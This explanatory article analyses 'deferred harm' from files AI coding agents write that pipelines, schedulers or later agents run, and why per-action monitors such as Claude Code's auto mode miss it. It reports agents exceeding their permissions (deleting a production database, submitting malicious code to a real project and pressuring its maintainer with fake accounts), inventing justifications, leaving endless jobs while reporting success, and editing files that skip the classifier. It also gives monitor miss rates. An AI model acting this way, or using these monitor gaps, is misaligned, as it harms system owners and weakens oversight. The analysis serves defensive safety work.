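# Harm from files that AI agents write and other systems run later

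## Agents, monitors and files that run later

Deferred harm is damage that occurs when another system runs a file that an AI agent wrote earlier. The agent may only have saved text, such as a line in a deployment script, a setting or a schedule entry. Minutes or months later, a program with its own permissions acts on that text and causes the damage. People cause similar accidents, since a badly edited configuration file can take down a service long after the edit. But Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) point out in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* that AI agents now write a growing share of these files, including the ones that define servers, networks and access rights. Software teams' main defences are reading the changed lines before accepting them, analysing a change before a tool applies it, and recording where each file came from and exactly which content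 a person approved.

### Agents and the checks on them

An agent is an AI model that works toward a goal by calling tools. A user types a request, such as a bug to fix. The model reads some files, proposes an action, receives the result and proposes another, until it treats the task as complete. Each proposed action is a tool call, such as opening a file, replacing lines or running a command. An ordinary program called the agent runtime shows requests to the user and carries out the calls. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, guidance from a nonprofit that works on software security, lists what coding agents do on their own in 2026: run shell commands, install packages, edit files, run tests, reach the network and push code to shared repositories. Many developers let agents do all this without asking, and the agent then works with the developer's full permissions.

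An action-level monitor is a person, a rule or a model that allows or blocks each tool call before it runs. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, offers all three. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the program in Manual mode asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Users can also write rules that deny an action, require the program to ask first, or allow the action. The program checks them in that order and applies the first match. Anthropic explains that the program enforces these rules, not the model, so instructions in a prompt can change what the agent attempts but not what the program permits.

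In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, does most of the reviewing that the user would otherwise do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the standard setting for new sessions on several subscription plans from August 2026. If one of the user's rules matches a call, the program normally follows that rule. The agent can mostly read files and make ordinary edits inside the project folder without review. The remaining calls, chiefly shell commands and network operations, go to the classifier. When the program itself sends the request, the classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but not their results, so that hostile text in a web page cannot influence it directly. Files that hold repository state or the agent's own configuration have stricter rules.

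The classifier's default block list includes production deployments, grants of access permissions and mass deletion of cloud storage. It also includes committing or pushing a change that would send secrets outside the repository when it runs. An action-level monitor can therefore partly account for what a file will do later, although it has to judge this while looking at one proposed call.

### Repositories, pipelines and digests

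Developers keep a project's files in a repository, together with the earlier versions of those files. Each saved version of the project, called a commit, captures every file at one moment, and the working tree is the editable copy that people and agents change between commits. Commits sit on branches, which are parallel lines of work, and most projects treat one branch, the default branch, as the official version. A contributor who wants to change it usually pushes commits to a side branch and opens a pull request, a page where colleagues can read the changed lines, comment on them and merge them into the default branch. Barrak and colleagues describe a pull request for infrastructure as both a proposed change and a decision about whether to accept it.

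A pipeline is an automated sequence that builds, tests or deploys software when an event triggers it. On the code-hosting service GitHub, a pipeline is defined by a file called a workflow, which is stored in the repository with the code. According to GitHub's *Workflows*, a workflow lists the events that start it and contains one or more jobs. Each job runs on a machine called a runner and consists of steps, each of which runs a script or a reusable extension. When an event occurs, GitHub searches the commit attached to it for workflow files and starts the ones whose triggers match. The runner uses the version of the workflow in that commit.

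The runner uses an access token that GitHub creates for each job, not the account of whoever wrote the file. The token is limited to the repository that contains the workflow and expires when the job finishes. On GitHub's own machines, a job and its token can last at most six hours. A job that deploys software to a cloud provider needs further credentials, which projects commonly store as secrets and pass to the job. A pull request from a fork, which is a separate copy of the repository under another account, ordinarily gets a read-only token and no other secrets, according to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*.

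Reviewers and pipelines can use a digest to tell whether a file has changed since someone looked at it. A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's bytes with a fixed function, commonly SHA-256, which produces 256 bits whatever the file's size. The same bytes always give the same digest, and in practice any edit, even to one character, gives a different one. Someone who approves a file can store its digest with the approval, and a checker can recompute the digest before the file runs and compare the two. In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) says that a record storing a file's digest binds that file. A matching digest shows that the content is the same, but not whether it is safe or who wrote it.

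### How Terraform changes infrastructure

In infrastructure as code, text files describe servers, networks and permissions, and a tool creates or changes these to match the files. An edit to such a file has no effect on the running system until a tool applies it. The edit can then open a network path, grant a permission or start expensive machines. HashiCorp's Terraform is a widely used tool of this kind, and its terms appear throughout the literature on reviewing infrastructure changes.

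The configuration is the set of text files in which people or agents declare what should exist, such as two web servers and a storage bucket that only those servers may read. Larger projects group the files into directories called modules, and one file can load a whole module by naming its location.

Terraform's state file records the real objects that Terraform manages. A configuration might declare a server named "foo" whose ID at the cloud provider is i-abcd1234, and the state file links the two. Early prototypes used tags on the cloud objects instead of a state file, but HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* says this failed because some resources, and some providers, do not support tags. By default, Terraform keeps the state in a local file, terraform.tfstate. Teams generally move it to shared storage with a lock, so that two people cannot run Terraform at once or work from different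 versions of the state.

Terraform also uses the state file to interpret deletions. If someone deletes the lines that declare a server, the state file still links that server to a real machine, and Terraform plans to destroy the machine. It has to destroy resources in the right order, such as a server before the subnet it belongs to, and it works out that order from dependencies it saved earlier in the state file, because the deleted lines can no longer supply them. A short deletion in a text file can therefore lead Terraform to remove something large. HashiCorp's command for destroying everything managed from a working directory behaves exactly as if the user had deleted every resource from the configuration and applied the result.

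The plan is the list of what Terraform would create, change or destroy. To make one, as HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* lays out, Terraform

1. reads the current condition of the real objects, to bring its state up to date;
2. compares the configuration with that state and notes the differences;
3. proposes actions that would make the real objects match the configuration.

Planning does not change the real infrastructure. Developers often run a plan just to preview an edit before they ask colleagues to review it, though other changes to the system can make the eventual effect differ from an early plan. Teams with very large systems sometimes skip reading live objects because it takes too long, and Terraform then treats its stored state as accurate.

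Terraform's apply command carries out changes. By default, it makes a new plan, displays it and waits for the user to confirm, unless the user has told it to skip confirmation. It can also carry out the exact changes in a plan saved earlier to a file. HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* notes that this lets a team run what it approved even if the configuration has since changed. A saved plan needs some care because it contains the full configuration and may hold passwords in readable form.

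### One edit, from writing to execution

Suppose a company runs a small website on one server and wants a second. Its repository is laid out much like an example from Hossen. A directory of Terraform files describes the server, and a step in a workflow file, deploy.yml, runs Terraform's apply command with the confirmation prompt turned off, because nobody is there to answer it. A developer asks an agent to add the second server.

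The agent reads the directory and makes a tool call that changes a number in one Terraform file from 1 to 2. The action-level monitor receives an edit to a text file inside the project, with no command that touches the cloud, and allows it. The website has not changed. The agent then commits the edit to a side branch, pushes the branch and opens a pull request. A separate workflow, which this company has set to run on pull requests, makes a plan and posts it for reviewers. The plan would add one server and would not change or destroy anything.

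A colleague reads the changed line and the plan, finds both as expected, and merges the change. The merge pushes a new commit to the default branch, and every push to that branch starts deploy.yml. GitHub reads the workflow from the new commit and assigns the job to a runner, which copies the repository's files, obtains the company's cloud credentials and runs apply. Terraform makes a new plan and requests one more server from the cloud provider. The agent's session may have ended days earlier.

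This sequence has the parts common to every case of deferred harm. The edited Terraform file is the artifact, a file or record that an agent leaves behind and that another system can later execute or follow. The pipeline is the executor, the system that runs the artifact with its own permissions. An executor can also be a person, such as an engineer who runs a script they found in the repository. The push that followed the merge is the trigger, the event that makes the executor run the artifact.

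Creating the server took three different sets of permissions. The agent needed only the right to edit files, push a side branch and open a pull request. The colleague needed the right to merge, and may well have had no access to the cloud account. The credentials that created the server belonged to the pipeline. The agent edited a file that the workflow leads to, not deploy.yml itself. That file is part of what Hossen calls the authority set, which is all the repository files that an approved run is configured to read.

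### Artifacts by trigger

A push to the default branch is one trigger among several. The table sorts common artifacts by the event that starts them.

| Trigger | Typical artifact | Executor | Whose permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a project | Editor tasks, project settings, shell start-up files | The code editor or its terminal | The person who opened the project |
| Committing or pushing, on a developer's machine | Git hooks | Git | The account that ran the git command |
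| Pushing or merging, on a hosting service | Workflow files and the scripts they call | The pipeline's runner | The job's token, plus any secrets the project gives it |
| Applying infrastructure | Terraform configuration and modules | Terraform, started by a person or a pipeline | The cloud credentials available to that run |
| A timer | Scheduled workflows, scheduled jobs on a server | The pipeline service or the server's scheduler | The job's token and secrets, or the account that owns the schedule |
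| Installing or building a package | Install scripts, build files | The package manager or build tool | The developer or pipeline that started the install or build |
| A later agent reading an instruction file | Project instructions for agents | The later agent | That agent's session, often with the developer's own access |

Opening a folder in a modern code editor can run programs. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's editor, keeps task definitions and project settings in a folder inside the repository, so everyone who copies the repository receives them. Tasks can run scripts, and some settings name programs for the editor to launch. Master.dev's *Make VS Code Automatically Run Your Project Startup Commands* shows how a developer can set a task to start whenever someone opens the folder. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* describes a safeguard called Restricted Mode, which disables or limits agents,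 the terminal, tasks, debugging, extensions and some settings in an unfamiliar folder until the user chooses to trust that folder and its subfolders.

Hooks are programs that git, the tool that manages most repositories, runs at set points such as a commit or a push. By default they are stored in git's own directory within the project, but a configuration setting can point git to a different directory. According to the Git manual, git ignores any hook that lacks execute permission. Commit hooks run on the developer's machine, so they can access whatever the developer's account can access. Some push hooks run instead on the server that receives the push.

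Timers separate writing a file from running it most completely, because no person has to act when the file runs. GitHub runs scheduled workflows only from the latest commit on the default branch, so a schedule that an agent adds on another branch does nothing until someone merges it. After that, it runs repeatedly. GitHub may delay scheduled runs or drop some when load is high, and it disables schedules in public repositories after 60 days without activity.

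Packages are bundles of reusable code that a project downloads, and some include scripts for the package manager to run during installation. npm, the package manager for JavaScript, long ran every dependency's scripts automatically. In July 2026, version 12 began skipping them unless the project has explicitly allowed them, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced. A project allows them through an entry in package.json, a file in the repository. At the end of an install, npm lists the packages whose scripts it skipped so that a developer can review them. Build files are a broader category, and OWASP asks reviewers to treat any file that runs automatically during a build, install, test or deployment as security-critical.

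Unlike the other entries in the table, an instruction file need not contain any code. It is plain text, usually named something like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that tells coding agents how to work in a project, such as which test command to use, which style to follow and which directories to leave alone. Agents read it at the start of later sessions, and OWASP warns that whoever can modify it, including the agent, can steer every session that follows. The effect is less certain than with a script, since a model interprets the text and may not follow it. The later agent's tool calls also pass through whatever monitor that session has. An instruction to skip the tests can change what the agent tries to do, but it does not grant the agent permissions that its runtime withholds.

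## What counts as deferred harm

The route that gave the website its second server can also end in an outage or a deleted database. Such a case is deferred harm if it meets three conditions:

1. An agent makes or alters an artifact.
2. An executor other than the agent's own session runs the artifact.
3. The damage occurs at that run.

A session is an agent's work from the user's request to the last tool call. Altering an artifact includes deleting lines from it or leaving out a value. Damage covers lost data, outages, leaked secrets and unwanted bills.

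The definition sets no minimum delay. A workflow may start seconds after a push, while a yearly job may not run for eleven months. Harm also counts as deferred when a colleague approves and merges the bad change, because the agent wrote it and the pipeline ran it.

### Mistakes, injected instructions and malice

Suppose a Terraform file sets a cloud database's backup retention to 30 days, and an agent changes the 30 to a 1. The agent may have misread a request to cut storage costs, followed an injected instruction (hostile text placed in a web page or document so that a model will treat it as a command), or pursued an aim that its user never approved. The edited file is the same in all three cases, and once the pipeline applies it, the cloud provider starts deleting backups that are more than a day old.

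Motive is a poor test of whether a case counts as deferred harm, because investigators often cannot establish it, even when they can read everything a model wrote while it worked. Motive does matter when choosing a defence, because an author who wants a bad change to pass can make it look routine.

### Neighbouring kinds of failure

A harmful direct command does its damage during the tool call itself. In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A single request to Railway, the company's cloud host, deleted the database and the backups stored on the same volume.

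A press report in the AI Incident Database (2026) describes the earlier steps. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token from a file unrelated to its task. The disruption lasted about 30 hours. The news item *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* reports that the data was eventually recovered, but cautions that some details rest on the chatbot's own explanation.

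The PocketOS data loss does not fit the definition because the agent sent the deletion request itself rather than leaving a file for another system to run. The data was gone within seconds. The harm was direct for the same reason when an agent used Terraform to delete the database of DataTalks.Club, a course platform.

Damage from a script is deferred if the agent saves the script and finishes, and another system, such as a nightly job, runs it later. Agents often run a script moments after writing it. The script is still an artifact, but any damage is direct because the agent's own session runs it. The command that starts the script is another tool call, and a monitor can read the script before allowing that call. The same script can cause both direct and deferred harm if the agent runs it and a nightly job runs it again.

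A logic bomb is code that someone deliberately hides in a program to do damage when a set condition arises, such as a particular date. The damage would count as deferred harm if an agent planted the code and another system ran it, but not if a resentful employee planted it without an agent's involvement. Deferred harm doesn't require intent or concealment. An obvious mistake that an agent makes in a deployment script is enough, if nobody notices it before the next push.

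An ordinary software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the program's owner did not intend. Suppose an agent writes a login page with such a flaw. The server may run the page for months without damage until an attacker exploits the flaw. The first two conditions hold, but the damage depends on the attacker's later action as well as on the server running the page. A deliberate backdoor, such as the one a contributor planted in the compression library XZ Utils, also depends on an attacker using it.

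Harm from infrastructure code can be hard to classify. An agent's edit may open a private database to the internet when the pipeline runs, and a thief may or may not use the opening. Whether this is deferred harm depends on whether the exposure is itself damage. If the owner must now warn customers and replace every password, the run has caused damage even if nobody took anything. Exposing an empty test database does no damage unless someone later misuses the opening.

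The closest idea in earlier research is the latent configuration error. In *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016) studied settings that a program does not need when it starts, especially those that control how it handles failures. Many programs do not check these settings at start-up, so a wrong value stays latent until the program needs it. The error can then cause severe damage, for example by breaking the mechanism that should handle a failure. Administrators tend to miss these errors in both observation and testing.

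In their conference slides, Xu and colleagues describe the errors as bad values that system administrators put into configuration files, not faults in the program's code. The code reports a bad value only when it uses that value, for instance by returning an error or crashing, and by then it is too late. They built a tool to find these errors earlier, and it detected 31% more of them than existing tools did.

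An agent can also cause a latent configuration error, for example by entering the address of a standby server that does not exist. The main server might load that file at every start for a year without trouble. The run that matters for the third condition happens when the program uses the address, which in this case is when the main server fails and nothing takes over.

Latent configuration errors and deferred harm only partly overlap. Both people and agents make latent configuration errors, which always involve a bad value that a good enough check could in principle reject. Deferred harm can also come from a value that is valid in every technical sense. For example, a provider that keeps backups for one day because a file specifies one day is working correctly.

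### A blank field and a deleted cloud

In May 2024, a mistake made the year before deleted much of the computing environment of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. People made the mistake, not an AI agent, but the sequence otherwise closely matches deferred harm. The fund lost access to its Google Cloud systems on May 2 and came back online on May 15, according to TechSpot.

Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the cause to early 2023, when Google's operators were setting up one of UniSuper's private clouds, a group of machines reserved for a single customer. The fund needed its capacity in specific places, so the operators used an internal tool outside the usual process. They followed Google's control procedures but left one field blank. The system filled it with a default that nobody knew about at the time, which gave the private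 cloud a one-year term and scheduled automatic deletion at the end.

After the term ended, the system deleted the private cloud. Google warns customers before it carries out a deletion they requested. UniSuper received no warning because the blank field, not a customer request, triggered this deletion.

The deletion affected one of UniSuper's several private clouds and no other Google customer. Teams from both companies worked around the clock for several days to rebuild the network and security settings, restore the applications and recover the data. TechSpot reported that the fund also lost access to its backups. But Google said that the backups in its storage service survived and, together with other companies' backup software, sped up the recovery.

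If an agent had filled in the form, the case would meet all three conditions. The stored record with its one-year term was the artifact, Google's deletion system was the executor, and the end of the term was the trigger. The later steps would have run the same way whether a person or an agent made the entry.

Someone checking the operators' form would have seen an empty field and no instruction to delete anything, because that instruction came from the executor's default. Google retired the internal tool in late 2023, months before the deletion, but the record the tool had created still took effect. Switching off an agent would likewise leave the artifacts it wrote in place. To deal with both problems, Google's engineers corrected the behaviour that had marked the private cloud for deletion, cleaned the system's database, and manually reviewed every private cloud for the same fault.

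### Malicious code submitted during a safety test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a deliberate attempt by an agent in the summer of 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. It ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs, with tasks such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in some runs without that fault.

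In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went outside the test and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 from nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated public open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on July 28 and stopped every run within an hour. They found no resulting real-world harm.

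The submitted code was an artifact. If the maintainer had merged it, the executors would have been the computers of anyone who later installed or built the project. The maintainer never merged it, so the case was only an attempt at deferred harm. One member of the public opened the code, but suspected it was malicious and did so in an isolated environment. The fake accounts and the messages to real people were direct actions.

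In a less prominent part of the incident, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, with directions for reusing the accounts and files it had left. Later agents in the test found the messages and used what they described. This meets the second condition, even without a harmful program, because the later agents were separate sessions acting on stored text.

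On October 23, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the model's behaviour. For AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the session from just before the submission. A long session produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the runtime periodically condenses earlier work into a summary. The researchers edited this summary and let the model continue. A simulator with no internet access answered its tool calls, so nothing the model did could reach a real person.

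The edits inserted as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four in place, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They note that operators would normally put such a limit in the main instructions, not in a summary.

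Mythos 5 often justified the attack by stating that the maintainer was simulated. It cited the project's CLAUDE.md file as one reason, although a human developer who uses coding agents would have one too. Every justification that Järviniemi and colleagues classed as clearly invalid supported treating the maintainer as simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. They interpret this as motivated reasoning, probably to finish the task, but have only indirect evidence for the cause. The behavior is hard to label as malice or error, because the model disguised code it had written to do harm but described its target as part of an exercise. Whether the case meets the three conditions does not depend on that label.

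Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether the behaviour was limited to one session. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its reasoning when it did not go ahead.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
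| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 stopped at practical obstacles, so its rate of zero might rise where there are fewer of them. The newer Anthropic models' low figures may be partly due to the models recognising the test and holding back. They raised the possibility that they were in a test of their alignment, meaning their readiness to act as intended, far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic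 disagree about whether this awareness or better training explains the improvement. GPT-6 Astra's figure may instead be too high, because the model stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently on a real network. All these rates come from hacking challenges with safety filters off, so they don't show how often agents plant harmful code during ordinary programming.

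### Jobs that agents leave behind

Routine requests can also leave something running. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents used OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to messaging, memory and a scheduler. They ran around the clock on isolated virtual machines and could run any command. In one set of trials, a tester who did not own the agents tried to draw them into endless loops.

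The first attempt failed. An agent named Ash watched for changed files for about three minutes, found that nothing more was happening and stopped. The tester then asked it to write the time of each check into a file and to monitor that file in case it went stale. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and said the setup was complete. Neither script had a stopping condition. When the tester asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash said they would waste resources and create processes that would be hard to stop later. It left both scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

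In another trial, the tester told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to keep replying to each other. They did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that providers use to measure a model's work. Flux also created a scheduled job that would check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

Flux's job is a small but real example of deferred harm. The schedule entry was the artifact, OpenClaw's scheduler was the executor, and each run used a little of the owner's computing capacity on a task that nobody had asked to continue forever. Ash's scripts are harder to classify. Ash started them itself, which makes the harm direct on a strict reading, but they kept running long after the agent had turned to other things. A reasonable test is whether the scripts would start again after the machine restarted. If a saved file would start them again, that file is an artifact and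 the later harm is deferred. Otherwise the harm is direct, because the agent's own command caused it.

OpenClaw is also a borderline case for what counts as "the agent's own session". Every 30 minutes by default, it prompts the agent to follow a checklist file that the agent can edit. These prompts run in the agent's main session, whereas scheduled jobs can run in separate ones. If an agent added a bad item to its checklist in the afternoon and acted on it that night, the second condition would not strictly hold, even though the owner might be asleep by then.

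Shapira and colleagues' trials show that agents will turn a passing request into a permanent job and report success. The tester was trying to cause this, so the trials don't show how often it happens in normal use. Bugs also kept many of OpenClaw's scheduled tasks from running, so the same behavior could do more harm on a more reliable system.

### Why cases are hard to count

Public incident collections are better for finding cases than for counting them. The OECD runs a monitor that labels events as AI incidents or hazards. One entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), has a machine-written summary of what the agent deleted and how the outage harmed the company, with reasons for the label. The AI Incident Database includes press reports on the same event. Both sources describe the agent's request and its immediate effect, which shows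 that the harm was direct.

To count deferred harm, a collection would have to record who or what wrote the artifact, what ran it and when the damage occurred. Authorship is the easiest of these to lose. Google used an internal review to trace UniSuper's outage to a field left blank the year before. A journalist covering an outage may have no reason to ask whether an agent once edited a setting, and no way to find out. Collections that depend on press coverage will therefore tend to over-represent cases like PocketOS, where the agent's role is obvious within minutes.

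AI companies can search their own records for incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, but it missed some sessions that also had internet access, and a fourth incident was found among those. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training environments and other logs. An initial filter selected 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

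Even a search of that size would not yield a count of deferred harm, because Anthropic was looking for unauthorised access instead. A transcript also ends with the session, so it can show that an agent saved a file, but not what the file did when a pipeline ran it the following week. A reliable count would have to link agents' transcripts to the records of the systems that later ran their files, and other organisations usually own those records.

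### The same text in two repositories

Two hypothetical repositories have identical contents. Each has a Terraform configuration that declares a web server and a database, and a workflow that applies the configuration after every push to the default branch. In both, an agent deletes the lines that declare the database, and a colleague merges the change. The edited files match byte for byte, so their digests match. Reviewers of the two pull requests would see the same changed lines.

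The first repository is a new copy of a programming course exercise. Its workflow has never run, and its state file is empty. When the merge starts the workflow, Terraform finds no database to remove and creates one web server. The second repository belongs to an online shop, which keeps its state file in shared storage outside the repository. That file links the deleted lines to a live database of customer orders, so Terraform destroys the database.

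The same text could affect the shop differently under other circumstances. If the pipeline's credentials allowed it to create resources but not delete them, the cloud provider would refuse the request and the orders would survive. If the workflow started only when an engineer pressed a button, nothing would happen until then. If the shop had moved its orders elsewhere a month earlier, the deletion would be useful cleanup. The harm depends on the state file, the executor's permissions, the trigger and what the owner still needs, and only the trigger is in the repository.

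## Why monitors of single actions miss it

A monitor that checks one action at a time would have received the same text in the online shop's repository as in the harmless course exercise. It could have allowed every call the agent made, and the shop would still have lost its customers' orders after the merge.

The argument behind this example has three premises:

1. The monitor decides when the agent proposes an action, using only the information it receives at that point.
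2. What a file will do depends on its executor, the executor's permissions and the state of the world at the run.
3. The run is not the agent's action, so the agent's monitor never gets to judge it.

If all three hold, a series of actions can lead to harm even if each one passes the monitor, though the argument doesn't show that this is common. It can happen even with a careful monitor, because on the day of the edit, nobody may know whether the shop will have moved its orders elsewhere by the time a colleague merges the change.

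Each premise has exceptions. A monitor can read a file's contents as well as a command, many effects are clear from the text, and a company can also monitor the system that runs the file. Claude Code's auto mode is a useful case for judging how much these exceptions matter, because Anthropic has published its design, error rates and revisions, and outside researchers have tested it.

### Auto mode's three tiers

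Anthropic built auto mode because people stop paying attention when a program asks for permission too often. Users were accepting 93% of the prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the March 2026 design, which sorted tool calls into three tiers. The first tier covered read-only calls and most calls that the user's own rules allowed, the second covered edits inside the project directory, and the third covered everything else. The classifier checked only the third tier.

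The classifier first gave a quick yes or no, and was instructed to block when in doubt. If it chose to block, it considered the same input again with written reasoning, which cleared most of the false alarms. It was instructed to judge what an action would do, not how the command looked. If an agent wrote a script and then ran it, the classifier was supposed to evaluate the script's contents. Under the default rules, it was also supposed to block the agent from installing recurring jobs that would weaken a system's security. Auto mode therefore covered some deferred harm from the start, but only if the agent set it up through a command.

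Anthropic said it let project edits skip the classifier because checking them would slow down routine coding and because people can review them in version control, with tools such as git that show what changed and can restore an earlier version. Version control is a sound safeguard for source code that does nothing until someone reviews, merges and builds it, but it protects less against files that run sooner. A code editor may run a task when someone opens the folder, and git may run a hook at the next commit, before anyone has opened a pull request. Restoring the old text also doesn't undo what an executor has already done with the new text. If the shop put its deleted lines back, Terraform would create a new, empty database.

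Anthropic's classifier received the agent's earlier tool calls, so it could connect a command to a file the agent had written before. It did not receive tool results. Anthropic also removed the agent's explanations so that they could not influence the classifier toward a bad decision. A known drawback of withholding tool results was that, if an agent proposed to cancel a job by its ID, the classifier could not tell whether the agent had looked up the ID or invented it.

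The classifier's lack of tool results is a bigger problem when an action's effect depends on a live system. Suppose the shop's agent had listed the contents of Terraform's state file and found the database of orders. That list would have been a tool result, so the classifier would not have received the most important fact about the deletion.

### Errors on commands

Anthropic measured the two-stage classifier on three sets of actions:

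| Test set | Number of actions | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Missed a dangerous action | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Missed a dangerous action | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. The 17% amounts to about nine missed actions, and because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the text revealed the action's effects and the classifier recognised the danger, but it wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. In one case, the user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request but not to overwrite the branch's history.

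In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison between auto mode and people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run.

The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, the testers refused six that it allowed, and 110 got past both. The testers also became less careful as a session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

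The study is good evidence that frequent permission prompts are a poor safeguard, but it tested commands, not files. The danger was visible in the prompt. Neither the testers nor auto mode had to judge an edit that looks routine but causes damage in a pipeline a week later. The programmer Simon Willison, who commented on the study the next day, noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. He accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results, especially on hostile instructions.

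Anthropic's figures also suggest that people's attention depends on what they are asked to approve. Users accept 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of the approaches Claude proposes for a whole task. They may read these proposals more carefully, or a whole approach may give them more to disagree with.

In another comparison, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Grading a session can find damage that happened while the agent worked, but it would tend to miss a bad setting that a pipeline applied the following week. The comparison therefore provides little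 evidence about deferred harm in either mode.

Giving the classifier more information can help. Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more details about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public and what state its files are in. Apollo then retested it, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Across both sets, the share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. So the limits on the information a monitor has are partly a design choice. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

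### Edits that skipped the classifier

The exemption for project edits mattered in an independent stress test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested auto mode with deliberately unclear requests. Its 128 prompts covered four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old git branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting old files from cloud storage. Some prompts named the exact item, while others gave a range or only mentioned that a stale job needed attention. For each prompt, a fixed list defined which items the user had authorised the agent to change.

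The agent, which ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, tried to change something 253 times. Another Claude model compared each attempt with the list, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

| Type of action | Unauthorised, allowed | Unauthorised, blocked | Authorised, allowed | Authorised, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 64 | 27 | 47 | 22 |
| File edits that skipped it | 51 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
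| Total | 115 | 27 | 89 | 22 |

Of the 253 actions, 93 (36.8%) were file edits exempt from the classifier's review. The user had not authorised 51 of these edits, and auto mode could not have blocked any of them. Overall, auto mode let through 81.0% of the unauthorised actions, but the exempt edits account for less than half of those misses. The classifier also let through 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed, and blocked nearly a third of the authorised ones.

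The test environment kept its lists of jobs, services and stored files in text files inside the project directory. When the agent could not find the command-line tool it expected, it edited the list directly. Of the 51 unauthorised edits, 49 came from the task of deleting files from cloud storage. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was not trying to evade the classifier. It used the most natural tool available, but auto mode was designed on the assumption that dangerous actions would go through the shell.

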